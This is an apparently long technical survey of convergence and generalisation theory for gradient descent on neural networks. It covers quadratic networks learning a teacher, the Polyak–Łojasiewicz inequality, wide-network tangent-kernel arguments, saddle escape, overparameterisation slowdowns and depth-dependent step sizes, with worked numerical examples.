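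With fewer than d(d+1)/2 examples, some network fits them all but is wrong on other inputs. For example, when d = 2, a teacher with output x₁² + x₂² gives both (1, 0) and (0, 1) the label 1. A single neuron with weights (1, 1) has output (x₁ + x₂)² and fits both examples, but it outputs 4 on the input (1, 1), where the teacher outputs 2. This network is rank-deficient and has zero training loss, so two examples are too few for an energy barrier. Adding (1, 1), with label 2, as a third example would rule this network out. Gamarnik and colleagues proved that whenever the number of examples is below d(d+1)/2, there is a perfectly fitting network whose generalisation error is at least as large as their lower bound for rank-deficient networks.

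Gradient descent stops at a small loss rather than at zero, so the guarantee also needs small loss to imply that M is near M*. The proof bounds ‖M − M*‖_F by a constant times √ε·d^(K₁+2K₂+7)/σ_min(W*), and the generalisation error by a constant times ε·d^(2K₁+4K₂+15)/σ_min(W*)². This step produces the exponent 18 + 8K₁/3 in the sample requirement, which is about d^20.7 when K₁ is just above 1. For ten inputs that is roughly 5 × 10²⁰ examples, although 55 determine the teacher exactly.

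Much of this gap comes from the method of proof. For general inputs, the argument allows the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of products of input coordinates to be as low as order d⁻⁴. For normal inputs, the formula for G(W) shows that the generalisation error is at least 2‖M − M*‖_F², with no power of d. Gamarnik and colleagues note that the sample bound can probably be improved.

### A start below the barrier

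The starting condition depends on σ_min(W*), which nobody training a network knows. Gamarnik and colleagues give a way to meet it when the teacher's weights are independent and random with mean zero and variance 1. They set the first d diagonal entries of W₀ to √m and all other entries to zero, so W₀ᵀW₀ = mI. The teacher's matrix W*ᵀW* also equals mI on average, and if m is much larger than d, all its eigenvalues are close to m.

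If the weights and inputs are normally distributed, the entries of W*ᵀW* − mI have variance m off the diagonal and 2m on it. The expected generalisation error at the start is therefore 2md(d + 2), or about 2md². The barrier is about σ_min(W*)⁴, which is close to m² for large m. So m has to exceed roughly 2d², which explains the requirement m > Cd². With the more precise estimate σ_min(W*) ≈ √m − √d, the initial error falls below the barrier at about 460 neurons for d = 10 and about 26,000 for d = 100.

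The width condition concerns the teacher more than the trained network. Only d neurons have nonzero weights in W₀, and every update multiplies each row of W by the same matrix, so the other m − d neurons stay at zero throughout training. With ten inputs and 460 neurons, gradient descent changes at most 100 of the 4,600 weights, and a trained network with only ten neurons would follow the same path. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) points out that neurons beyond the first d do not expand what such a network can represent.

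A very wide random teacher is also easy to learn, because its output is close to m‖X‖², which is exactly the output of the starting network. The variance of the labels is about 2m²d, so the starting error is only about (d + 2)/m of that variance. In the example with ten inputs, the network accounts for about 97% of the variance before the first step, and the theorem covers learning the rest.

This kind of start can fail completely for less uniform teachers. Suppose W*ᵀW* is diagonal with entries 1 and 10 and the inputs are normal. The starting loss must be below about 1, but even the best multiple of the identity, 5.5I, has an expected error of 81.

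### Guarantees from any starting point

Two earlier papers avoid the barrier by using curvature as well as the gradient. *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee, 2017) proved that for a full-rank teacher and m ≥ d, every local minimum is global and every saddle has a direction of strictly negative curvature. The formula for the second derivative gives a short proof of this for the present model.

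Suppose W is rank-deficient or m is larger than d. Then some unit vector a satisfies aᵀW = 0. Take V = abᵀ for any unit vector b. The term ⟨WXᵢ, VXᵢ⟩ is zero for every example, so the second derivative in the direction V reduces to 4bᵀSb. If S has a negative eigenvalue, the loss curves downwards along V when b is the corresponding eigenvector. Otherwise, ⟨M*, S⟩ is at least zero, while ⟨M, S⟩ = 0 at a stationary point because WS = 0. The loss equals ⟨M, S⟩ − ⟨M*, S⟩, so it must be zero. In the remaining case, W has full rank and m = d, so S = 0 and the loss is again zero.

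The argument also covers approximate stationary points. If the gradient norm is at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −ε_H, then for m > d

F(W) ≤ ¼(ε‖W‖_F + ε_H‖W*‖_F²).

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues proved a similar bound for normal inputs. It needs no special starting point, but it requires the Hessian condition, which the descent inequality does not guarantee. At W = 0, for instance, the gradient is zero and S is minus the average of YᵢXᵢXᵢᵀ, so the loss curves steeply downwards. Gradient descent with occasional random noise finds points satisfying both conditions in polynomial time, but the result for plain gradient descent guarantees convergence only in the limit.

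The two theorems also cover different amounts of data. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues assume N ≤ cd² for a small constant c. Gamarnik and colleagues observe that this is below d(d+1)/2, and that with so few samples a perfect fit to the training data does not guarantee a small error on new inputs.

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues also prove a result that needs no teacher. If at least d output weights are positive and at least d are negative, which requires at least 2d neurons, the loss has no bad local minima for any data set and any labels. But two neurons with equal weights and opposite output signs cancel each other, however large their weights are. The starting sublevel set is therefore unbounded, and the earlier argument for bounding ‖W‖_F no longer works.

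In *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, Du and Lee (2018) extended the landscape result to any twice differentiable convex loss ℓ, with weight decay and arbitrary labels, again for m ≥ d. They also proved it for narrower networks with m(m + 1)/2 > N, after adding a small random term to the loss. For example, 14 neurons are enough for 100 examples with 50 inputs each. Weight decay also bounds ‖W‖_F. When ‖W‖_F ≤ B and the inputs are bounded, the gap between training and test loss is at most of order B²√(log d/N), regardless of width. Like the landscape theorem, these results do not bound the number of steps gradient descent takes.

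### Sharper results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has replaced the large powers of d in the sample sizes with nearly exact counts. A teacher with r < d neurons has only about rd free parameters, so it might be identifiable from far fewer than d(d+1)/2 examples. The theorem of Gamarnik and colleagues does not cover such a teacher, because its smallest singular value is zero, which removes the barrier.

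McRae (2025), in *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization*, proved that for normal inputs a number of examples proportional to rd is enough, provided the trained network has up to about r log d neurons. With noiseless labels, every point with zero gradient and no downward curvature then recovers the teacher exactly. Most earlier proofs for low-rank matrices assumed restricted isometry, meaning that the average squared measurement of any low-rank matrix is close to its squared norm. This condition fails here unless N is at least of order d², because for the matrix X₁X₁ᵀ/‖X₁‖², which has norm 1, the first example alone contributes ‖X₁‖⁴/N, or about d²/N, to the average. McRae needed only the lower bound in this condition for general matrices, and obtained it from the fact that neither XᵢXᵢᵀ nor WᵀW has negative eigenvalues.

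Extra neurons also helped in experiments with 50 inputs and a one-neuron teacher. McRae ran a curvature-based method on 100 random problems in each setting. Networks with three neurons recovered the teacher every time, while smaller ones failed on some of the same problems. *Low-rank matrix recovery landscapes beyond RIP with application to rank-one measurements* (McRae, 2026) treats measurements aᵢᵀMbᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ are independent random vectors. Its proof does not apply to quadratic networks, where the two vectors coincide, because the average squared measurement of a matrix A contains the extra term (tr A)².

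The choice of loss also affects how many examples are needed. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) considers a one-neuron teacher and a loss that falls as the correlation between outputs and labels rises, with the weights kept at a fixed length. Gradient flow on this loss is equivalent to the power method, which finds the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data. When N is much smaller than d log d, this eigenvector carries almost no information about the teacher.

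*The Nuclear Route* (2025) derives exact limits for the minimisers of the training loss with weight decay when network width grows in proportion to d, including the number of examples at which the fit becomes unique. The analysis relies on the identity ‖W‖_F² = tr(WᵀW), which means that weight decay penalises the sum of the eigenvalues of M and so favours low-rank matrices.

These results describe the minimisers but leave open whether gradient descent reaches them. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) derives scaling laws for how the loss falls during training when the teacher's neurons differ in strength, both for gradient flow on the expected loss and for a version with finite steps and data. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow on the training loss,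 with the widths of both networks proportional to d and N proportional to d². They replaced the matrices XᵢXᵢᵀ, after centring, by Gaussian random matrices with the same mean and covariance. Parts of their derivation are not rigorous, but simulations with about 100 inputs agree with it. They predict that, with weight decay, gradient flow reaches the global minimum at every width down to a threshold below d, and gets stuck at a higher loss in narrower networks.

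## When a small gradient means a small training error

The two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² has a minimum of zero. At the point (0.001, 0.001), its gradient norm is only about 0.0014, but its value is almost ½. A training run that stops there with ε = 0.01 has reached an ε-stationary point without learning anything. A small gradient implies a small loss only if the slope is steep wherever the loss is well above its minimum. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality makes this condition precise.

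### The PL inequality and its rate

The inequality asks for a number μ > 0 such that

‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(w) − min F)

at every w in the region that gradient descent visits. The loss at an ε-stationary point is then within ε²/(2μ) of the minimum, which is 0.00005 for μ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

Boris Polyak introduced the condition in 1963 and proved that it makes gradient descent fast. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give a proof of a few lines. A step of size 1/β lowers the loss by at least ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2β), and by the PL inequality this is at least (μ/β)(F(w) − min F). So

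F(wₜ₊₁) − min F ≤ (1 − μ/β)(F(wₜ) − min F).

Each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the excess loss. Since 1 − μ/β is at most e^(−μ/β), the loss is within δ of the minimum after

(β/μ) ln(Δ/δ)

steps. For β = 100, μ = 1, Δ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ this is 1,382 steps, and each further decimal digit costs another 230. The general 2βΔ/ε² bound is much weaker here. A loss within δ follows from a gradient norm of √(2μδ), and the general bound allows 100 million steps to reach it.

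The PL inequality does not require convexity. Karimi and colleagues give the example x² + 3sin²(x), which satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32 even though its second derivative ranges from −4 to 8. But the inequality rules out any stationary point above the minimum, such as the local maximum of the double well. Karimi and colleagues note that typical deep networks have such points, so for these networks the inequality can hold only in part of the weight space.

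The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition has an advantage over convexity here because, as *Fit without fear* (2021) explains, it allows the minima to form a curved surface, as they usually do in overparameterised problems. The two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² is zero at (2, ½) and (½, 2), but about 0.16 at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25). A convex function cannot rise between two of its minima. This loss rises between any two points on the curve ab = 1 with a and b positive, however close they are, so it is not convex in any neighbourhood of a minimum.

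### The two-weight example

For F(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)² the gradient is (ab − 1)(b, a), and therefore

‖∇F‖² = 2F(a² + b²).

The PL inequality holds with equality if μ equals a² + b² at the current weights. *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (Xu, Min et al., 2025) uses this example to show how overparameterisation affects the PL constant μ and the smoothness constant β. The one-weight loss ½(x − 1)² has μ = β = 1 everywhere. When x is replaced by the product ab, no positive μ holds at the origin, and no finite β holds for arbitrarily large weights.

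Both constants exist along the run from (2, 0). The sum a² + b² is at least the imbalance a² − b², which starts at 4 and falls by at most 0.15 in total at step size 0.15, so we can take μ = 3.85. The earlier balance argument gave β ≤ 6.66. Each step then multiplies the loss by at most 0.42, which guarantees a gradient norm below 0.01 after 13 steps. The run took six steps, and the general bound is 67,000. The general bound is so much larger because it also covers losses whose gradient norm stays only slightly above ε throughout the descent, which the PL inequality rules out.

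Xu and colleagues extended this calculation to two-layer linear networks of finite width, with any loss that is smooth and strongly convex as a function of the product of the two weight matrices. The local PL constant is the strong convexity constant times σ_min(W₁)² + σ_min(W₂)², which corresponds to a² + b². If the steps are small enough, the imbalance between the layers changes little, which keeps the sum away from zero. If the hidden layer has at least as many neurons as inputs and outputs combined, a random start almost surely gives a positive lower bound on the PL constant, and hence a geometric rate. In experiments with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and 500 to 4,000 hidden neurons, the predicted curves followed the actual loss closely.

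### How extreme width supplies the inequality

Nonlinear networks need a different source for μ. Take a network with one output and the loss F(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (f(w; xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Let r be the vector of the N residuals f(w; xᵢ) − yᵢ, and let J be the matrix whose row i is the gradient of f(w; xᵢ) with respect to the weights. Then ∇F = Jᵀr/N and F = ‖r‖²/(2N), so

‖∇F‖² = rᵀJJᵀr/N² ≥ 2(λ_min/N)F,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. Researchers call this N × N matrix the tangent-kernel matrix. Wherever it is invertible, the PL inequality holds with μ = λ_min/N and a minimum of zero. That requires at least as many weights as examples, because otherwise J cannot have N independent rows. In the two-weight example J is the single row (b, a), and JJᵀ is a² + b².

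Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, built a general theory on this link and showed that wide networks satisfy the inequality on most of the weight space, though not all of it. The reason is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and output

f(w; x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x).

The signs aⱼ = ±1 are random and fixed, and gradient descent trains the vectors wⱼ from a random normal start. At initialisation, each entry of the tangent-kernel matrix is an average over m independent neurons, so for large m it is close to its expected value. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives this expected value as cos θ·(π − θ)/(2π) for the ReLU activation, σ(z) = max(z, 0), and two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ. With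 two training inputs, the smallest eigenvalue of the expected matrix is 1/2 if they are at right angles, 1/3 at 60 degrees and 0.035 at 10 degrees, so nearly identical inputs make μ small.

A good matrix at the start would not help if training spoiled it. But under the PL inequality the path to zero loss is short. Per unit of distance travelled, gradient flow lowers the loss by ‖∇F‖, which is at least √(2μF). So √F falls by at least √(μ/2) per unit of distance and reaches zero within a distance of

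√(2F(w₀)/μ).

The inequality has to hold only in a ball of that radius around the start.

Width keeps J almost constant in this ball. If |σ″| is at most c and the inputs have length 1, the Hessian of the network's output has spectral norm at most c/√m. Moving the weights by R therefore changes each row of J by at most cR/√m. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ at the start. As long as R is at most √(λ₀m/N)/(2c), the smallest singular value of J stays above half its initial value, and μ is at least λ₀/(4N). The path is then no longer than √(8N·F(w₀)/λ₀), and it fits inside the ball if

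m ≥ 32c²N²F(w₀)/λ₀².

At this width gradient flow reaches zero training loss. The random signs keep F(w₀) from growing with m, so the total distance the weights travel does not grow either. This distance is spread over m neurons, so a typical wⱼ moves by order 1/√m.

ReLU has a kink at zero, so this argument does not cover it directly. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, found another way to show that the weights stay near their start. They proved that gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network converges to zero training loss at a geometric rate if no two inputs are parallel and the network is wide enough. In the restatement in *Fine-Grained Analysis*, the width must be of order

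N⁶/(λ₀⁴κ²p³),

where κ is the scale of the initial weights, p is the allowed probability of failure and λ₀ now belongs to the expected kernel matrix. For 1,000 examples, N⁶ alone is 10¹⁸ neurons.

Later proofs needed far fewer parameters. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) lists requirements of order N² for two-layer ReLU networks when only the first layer trains, and N⁸D¹² for networks of depth D. Training only the last layer needs order N, but that is essentially least-squares regression on random features. For two-layer networks with a smooth activation and both layers training, Song and colleagues proved that N^(3/2) parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 examples, this is about 32,000 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

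Critics of these theorems usually object more to the mechanism than to the width. If J hardly changes, the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point. Training then reweights the random initial features but hardly creates new ones. Researchers call this lazy training. Xu and colleagues cite work by Lenaic Chizat, Zhengdao Chen and others showing that it limits feature learning and substantially worsens performance on new data. Song and colleagues chose their initialisation partly to avoid lazy training, and their experiments suggest that it can be avoided.

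### Convergence from almost every start

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) does not confine its analysis to a small neighbourhood of the starting point, and so no longer guarantees zero loss. The theorem covers networks built from analytic blocks, including transformers that normalise the input to each block. From all starting points except a set of zero volume, gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size reaches a point with gradient norm at most ε. The proof excludes finitely many step sizes and may need an arbitrarily small rescaling of the blocks.

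Only one layer has to be wide. If inputs and outputs both have d coordinates, it is enough for the last feedforward block to have more than Nd hidden neurons. For 1,000 examples with d = 100, that means more than 100,000 neurons. This is mild compared with N⁶, but it still grows with the data. A million examples with d = 1,000 would need more than a billion neurons in one layer. The theorem also assumes squared loss and inputs drawn from a continuous distribution, so it does not cover sequences of discrete text tokens.

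Wang bounds the weights with what the paper calls a local dissipative condition. It fixes a stationary point w* and requires

∇F(w)·(w − w*) ≥ −ρ‖∇F(w)‖²

for every w within a distance R of w* whose gradient norm is above ε. The left-hand side is negative when a gradient step points away from w*, and the condition limits how strongly it may do so. One step changes the squared distance to w* by

−2η∇F(w)·(w − w*) + η²‖∇F(w)‖²,

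which is at most (2ρη + η²)‖∇F(w)‖². With a step size of at most 1/β, the descent inequality bounds the sum of η‖∇F(w)‖² over the run by 2F(w₀). If η is also at most 1 and ρ is not negative, the weights therefore stay within a radius R given by

R² = ‖w₀ − w*‖² + (4ρ + 2)F(w₀).

Wang uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that every continuously differentiable loss satisfies the condition with ρ = R/ε. The condition therefore excludes no smooth network, but with this ρ the formula makes R grow like 4F(w₀)/ε, which is about 400 for a starting loss of 1 and ε = 0.01. The permitted step size may then be tiny, because the smoothness constant is a polynomial in R. If the loss is convex near w*, ρ = 0 works and R stays moderate. Wang also estimates the step size under a common random initialisation, assuming that the tolerance ε is not too small and that the loss and gradient grow moderately.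 The estimate depends on the depth and the narrow dimensions of the weight matrices but not on the largest width, and it contains an unspecified exponent.

Wang proves that the tangent-kernel matrix is invertible at every iterate, so the PL inequality holds at each step with some positive μ. But μ may shrink from step to step, so this does not guarantee that the loss tends to zero. For example, if successive steps multiply the loss by at most 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on, the product of these bounds stays above ½.

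A second theorem in the same paper states that every stationary point outside a set of measure zero is a global minimiser. Outside that set, J has independent rows, so Jᵀr = 0 implies r = 0. However, the exceptional set can contain all the bad stationary points. In the two-weight example, J = (b, a) vanishes only at the origin, which has measure zero and is the saddle. Even if gradient descent never lands on the origin, it can reach nearby points, which all have small gradients and a loss near ½. Wang presents the theorem as a statement about the landscape and notes that gradient descent may still approach stationary points in the exceptional set.

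### Saddles and the time needed to leave them

Gradient descent on the two-weight loss rarely converges to the saddle at the origin. Each step multiplies a + b by 1 − η(ab − 1) and a − b by 1 + η(ab − 1). Near the origin ab − 1 is about −1, so a + b grows by a factor of about 1 + η while a − b shrinks. If a + b is exactly zero it stays zero, so gradient descent from (1, −1) with a small step size converges to the saddle. The starts with a + b = 0 form a line, which a random start misses with probability one. The 2016 theorem on random starts generalises this to all strict saddles, where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

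Starting close to the line adds only a little time. At step size 0.1, a + b takes about 73 steps to grow from 0.001 to 1, and about 145 from 0.000001.

Several saddles in a row cause a much longer delay than one, and Du and colleagues used such a sequence in 2017 to obtain their exponential delay. Suppose the loss near the first saddle is −x₁² + 2x₂² + 2x₃² + …, and that at each later saddle the next coordinate becomes the escape direction. With step size 0.1, the escaping coordinate grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, while later coordinates shrink by a factor of 0.6. If all coordinates start at 0.1, x₁ reaches 1 after 13 steps. By then x₂ is about 0.00013 and takes another 50 steps to reach 1. After those 63 steps of shrinking, x₃ takes another 190. The tenth saddle takes about 2.2 million steps.

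Random noise stops the unused coordinates from becoming so small. If noise restored the escaping coordinate to 0.001 at each saddle, every exit in this example would take about 38 steps. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, turned the idea into an algorithm:

1. Run gradient descent until the gradient norm falls below a threshold.
2. Add a small random vector, drawn uniformly from a ball, and continue for a fixed number of steps.
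3. If the loss has not fallen by a set amount, return the point from before the noise. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The algorithm works because the starting points that would remain stuck near a saddle form a thin band, and a random point in the ball is unlikely to land in it.

Jin and colleagues assume that the Hessian is Lipschitz with constant L₂. With probability at least 1 − p, the algorithm then finds a point where the gradient norm is at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(L₂ε), in a number of steps of order

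(βΔ/ε²) log⁴(nβΔ/(ε²p))

for n weights. This is the count for an ε-stationary point times a logarithmic factor. The factor is not always small: for 101,000 weights, β = 100, Δ = 1 and ε = p = 0.01, the fourth power of the natural logarithm is about 800,000. The result also does not guarantee a low loss by itself. That requires every local minimum to be global, as in the quadratic networks with a full-rank teacher.

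Deeper networks have saddles that these theorems do not cover. For example, the three-weight loss ½(xyz − 1)² has a zero Hessian at the origin, because its lowest-order non-constant term there is −xyz. *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up* (Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, 2026) studies such saddles by restricting this lowest-order term, P, to the unit sphere. It requires that wherever P is stationary on the sphere with a value of zero or more, P curves downwards in some direction along the sphere. If these stationary points are also isolated, gradient flow converges to the saddle only from a measure-zero set of starting points. The three-weight example satisfies both requirements. For linear networks of any depth, the origin usually satisfies the curvature requirement, but the stationary points need not be isolated. Achour and colleagues conjecture that the result holds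 without isolation.

Their theorem gives no escape time, and the time can be long even in the small example. If all three weights equal s, gradient flow near the origin increases s at a rate of about s², so s takes about 1,000 units of time to grow from 0.001 to order 1. With two weights the rate is about s, and the same growth takes about 7 units.

### When spare weights slow gradient descent down

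Extra weights can also weaken the PL inequality near the minimum. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, trained networks of ReLU neurons to imitate one ReLU neuron on normally distributed inputs. Earlier work had shown that with a single trained neuron, the loss falls exponentially with the number of steps T. Xu and Du proved that with two or more trained neurons and a small random start, gradient descent reduces the loss at least as fast as T⁻³, up to a constant factor. They also proved a matching lower bound for gradient flow.

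The neurons can share the teacher's weight vector v between them in many ways, as long as they all point in the same direction as v. Gradient descent quickly gets their sum right, but small sideways differences between neurons die out only like 1/T, and the loss is at least of the order of their cube. In place of the PL inequality, where the gradient norm is at least a constant times F^(1/2), Xu and Du proved the weaker bound

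‖∇F‖ ≥ cF^(2/3)

near the minimum. Under gradient flow this makes F^(−1/3) grow at least in proportion to time, which gives the T⁻³ rate. If the loss is T⁻³ exactly, reaching 10⁻⁶ takes 100 units of time and reaching 10⁻⁹ takes 1,000. A small gradient also tells less about the loss. For c = 1 and ε = 0.01 the loss is at most 0.001, compared with 0.00005 under the PL inequality with μ = 1.

*How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* (Xiong, Ding and Du, 2023) found a similar slowdown in recovering a rank-r matrix from linear measurements. The model represents the matrix as XXᵀ, where X has k columns. If k = r, the squared error falls exponentially. The paper proves that if k > r, the squared error from a small random start falls no faster than T⁻², even when the measurements determine the matrix completely.

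The rate comes from spare columns, which have to shrink to zero. In the simplest case, with one spare column w, gradient flow minimises ½(w²)² = ½w⁴. The gradient is 2w³ and w² falls like 1/(4T), so the loss is about 1/(32T²). Quadratic networks have the same form, since their output depends on WᵀW. The PL constant derived for them was proportional to σ_min(W*)², which is zero when the teacher has fewer than d neurons.

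Xiong and colleagues proved that using two different factors, FGᵀ, restores the exponential rate when the measurements nearly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. In the simplest case the loss is ½(ab)², and ‖∇F‖² = 2F(a² + b²) still holds. The imbalance a² − b² never changes under gradient flow, so the PL inequality holds with μ = |a² − b²|. Starting at scale α makes μ of order α², and the general theorem has the matching rate exp(−Ω(α²T)), where Ω(α²T) means at least a constant multiple of α²T. At α = 0.01 that rate is 10,000 times slower than at α = 1. Xiong and colleagues therefore modified a single step of gradient descent to increase the imbalance, after which the rate no longer depends on α.

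These slowdowns do not contradict the theorems for wide networks. Xu and Du measure the loss over all possible inputs, and Xiong and colleagues' lower bound uses the error on the whole matrix. Their models therefore have more weights than they need to represent the target, but no more weights than conditions to satisfy. The tangent-kernel argument needs a finite data set with fewer examples than weights, so that JJᵀ can be invertible even though many weights are redundant.

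## How depth and growing weights weaken the guarantee

Extreme width can keep the weights near their starting values, and balance between layers keeps them bounded in linear networks. Neither argument applies to an ordinary deep network, whose weights may grow during training and raise the curvature. In August 2026 Mu and Klabjan proved that gradient descent still reaches approximate stationary points, at any width and depth and from any starting point, if the step size shrinks as the weights grow. The number of steps required rises steeply with depth.

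### Why every layer adds to the curvature

A network with D layers alternately multiplies a signal by a weight matrix and applies the activation function. Let ‖w‖ be the Euclidean norm of all the weights together, and suppose it is at least 1. Each matrix stretches a signal by at most a factor of ‖w‖, so the signal entering layer ℓ has size at most of order ‖w‖^(ℓ−1). The derivative of the output, backpropagated through the D − ℓ layers above, has size at most of order ‖w‖^(D−ℓ). The derivative with respect to the weights of layer ℓ is the product of these two, so its size is at most of order ‖w‖^(D−1) for every layer.

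The Hessian of the loss has two parts. One contains products of two first derivatives of the network's output and has order ‖w‖^(2D−2). The other comes from the curvature of the activations. At layer ℓ it contains two changes in the layer's input, each of order ‖w‖^(ℓ−1), and the derivative from the layers above, of order ‖w‖^(D−ℓ). The exponents add up to D + ℓ − 2, which is largest at the last layer, where it is also 2D − 2. No bound of lower degree can hold for all networks, because the second derivatives of the chain ½(w₁w₂⋯w_D − 1)² have degree 2D − 2.

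Mu and Klabjan turn this counting into an inequality for any two weight vectors w and v:

‖∇F(v) − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ K(1 + √F(w)) P(‖w‖, ‖v‖) ‖v − w‖.

Here P is the sum of all products ‖w‖ʲ‖v‖ᵏ with j + k ≤ 2D − 2, and K does not depend on the weights. (Wang uses a similar polynomial bound but leaves its exponent unspecified.)

The activation function must grow at most linearly, and its value and slope must both change at a limited rate. Linear, tanh, sigmoid and softplus activations qualify, as do GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU. ReLU does not qualify because its slope jumps at zero. The loss on each example must be nonnegative, and its slope must change at a limited rate as the network's output changes. Squared error and binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for two-class problems, both meet these conditions, provided the cross-entropy is computed from the raw output. The theorem covers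 networks with one output and no bias terms, with no assumptions about the data.

### A step size that follows the weights

A step size based on the Hessian at the current weights has two weaknesses: the curvature may be larger further along the step, and the step sizes may shrink so fast that their sum is finite. The inequality above deals with the first, because it holds for any two points. Integrating it along the segment from w to the next iterate leaves only quantities known at w, and gives the step size

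η = 1 / [ρ(1 + √F(w))(1 + ‖w‖ + ‖w‖² + … + ‖w‖^(2D−2))],

where ρ = 2^(2D+3)·D⁵·m·c. In this formula m is the size of the largest layer, counting the input, and c depends on the activation, the loss and the largest input coordinate. Each step then lowers the loss by at least η‖∇F(w)‖²/(2D).

The second weakness requires a limit on how fast the weights can grow. Mu and Klabjan obtain it by induction on ‖w‖^(2D−2), but there is a shorter route to the same rate:

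1. Let S be the sum of the first T step sizes. Adding up the decreases shows that the sum of η‖∇F‖² over these steps is at most 2D·F(w₀). The smallest squared gradient norm is therefore at most 2D·F(w₀)/S.
2. The weights travel at most the sum of η‖∇F‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most √(2D·F(w₀)·S), so ‖w‖ grows no faster than √S.
3. The step size is then at least of order 1/S^(D−1). If S increases by that much at every step, Sᴰ increases by roughly a constant, so S grows at least like T^(1/D).

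The smallest squared gradient norm therefore falls at least as fast as T^(−1/D), so the norm reaches ε after at most order ε^(−2D) iterations. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this is 10⁴ iterations for two layers and 10¹⁶ for eight, whereas 1/ε² is 100. The bound is polynomial in 1/ε for any fixed depth D, but its degree, 2D, grows with depth.

Weight decay led to the same count, because there too the weights may reach a norm of order 1/ε.

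### The size of the constants

If the weights stay within a ball of radius R, a constant step size works and the iteration count returns to order 1/ε² at every depth, but the constant in front is still exponential in depth. With R, the starting loss, m and c all set to 1, Mu and Klabjan's bound gives about 98,000/ε² iterations for two layers and 8 × 10¹²/ε² for eight.

The prescribed step is far too small to use. For depth 4, width 512, ‖w‖ = 30, and the loss and remaining constants equal to 1, ρ is 2³⁰, or about 10⁹, and the sum of powers of 30 up to the sixth is about 7.5 × 10⁸. These values give a step size of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. With a gradient of norm 1, a million such steps would move the weights by less than 10⁻¹².

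A norm of 30 is not unusual, since a 512 × 512 matrix whose random entries have variance 1/512 already has a Frobenius norm of about 23. But such a matrix stretches a signal by at most a factor of about 2, so much of the pessimism comes from using the norm of all the weights to bound the stretching in each layer.

In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan kept the dependence on ‖w‖ and the loss but replaced 1/ρ with α‖w₀‖^(2D−2), with α tuned to 0.75. In the example above, this makes the first step about 0.36, or 6 × 10¹⁷ times the theoretical value. They trained GELU networks of width 512 on CIFAR-10, using minibatches of 512 images. The scaled step size reduced the loss faster and more steadily than constant step sizes between 0.05 and 0.1. This supports the shape of the formula as a practical schedule, but it does not test the theorem, which requires full gradients and the much smaller theoretical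 steps. The comparison with constant step sizes also does not show whether this formula works better than other schedules that start high and decay.

To test the effect of depth alone, Mu and Klabjan built networks whose layers all reuse parts of one weight matrix, so adding layers does not add parameters. Deeper networks trained more slowly, with a longer plateau at the start. The two-layer network was the exception, as its loss dropped quickly but then stayed above all the others. Over 1,000 epochs its weights kept growing while its loss barely changed, which they interpret as convergence to a stationary point at infinity.

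They regard these results as evidence that the dependence on depth is real, but list it as an open question because nobody has proved a matching lower bound. Slower training on one data set is consistent with many possible dependences on depth, including much milder ones than ε^(−2D).

### Stationary points at infinity

Growing weights are normal in classification. Binary cross-entropy is positive for every finite output, so if a network can classify all its training examples correctly, it can usually lower the loss further by scaling up its weights. With one weight, one example x = 1 and the correct class positive, the loss is

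F(w) = ln(1 + e^(−w)).

The loss ln(1 + e^(−w)) has a slope of magnitude 1/(1 + e^w), and both the loss and the slope tend to zero only as w tends to infinity. With step size 1, w grows like ln t, and after t steps the loss and the slope are both close to 1/t. Starting from w = 0, gradient descent therefore reaches a slope of magnitude 0.01 after about 100 steps. The general bound, with β = 1/4 and Δ = ln 2, gives an upper limit of about 3,500 steps.

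Depth changes this example little. If we replace w with a product p of D equal weights, then for large p the loss is about e^(−p). The curvature is e^(−p) times a polynomial in the weights, so it shrinks as the weights grow. Mu and Klabjan's step size accounts for the polynomial but not for the factor e^(−p). The step size therefore shrinks as the weights grow, but this only offsets the polynomial growth of the squared gradient of p, so p still increases at each step by an amount proportional to e^(−p). Gradient descent then needs of order 1/ε steps, up to logarithms and constants that depend on D, compared with ε^(−2D) in the theorem. The weights grow only like (ln t)^(1/D), far more slowly than the proof allows.

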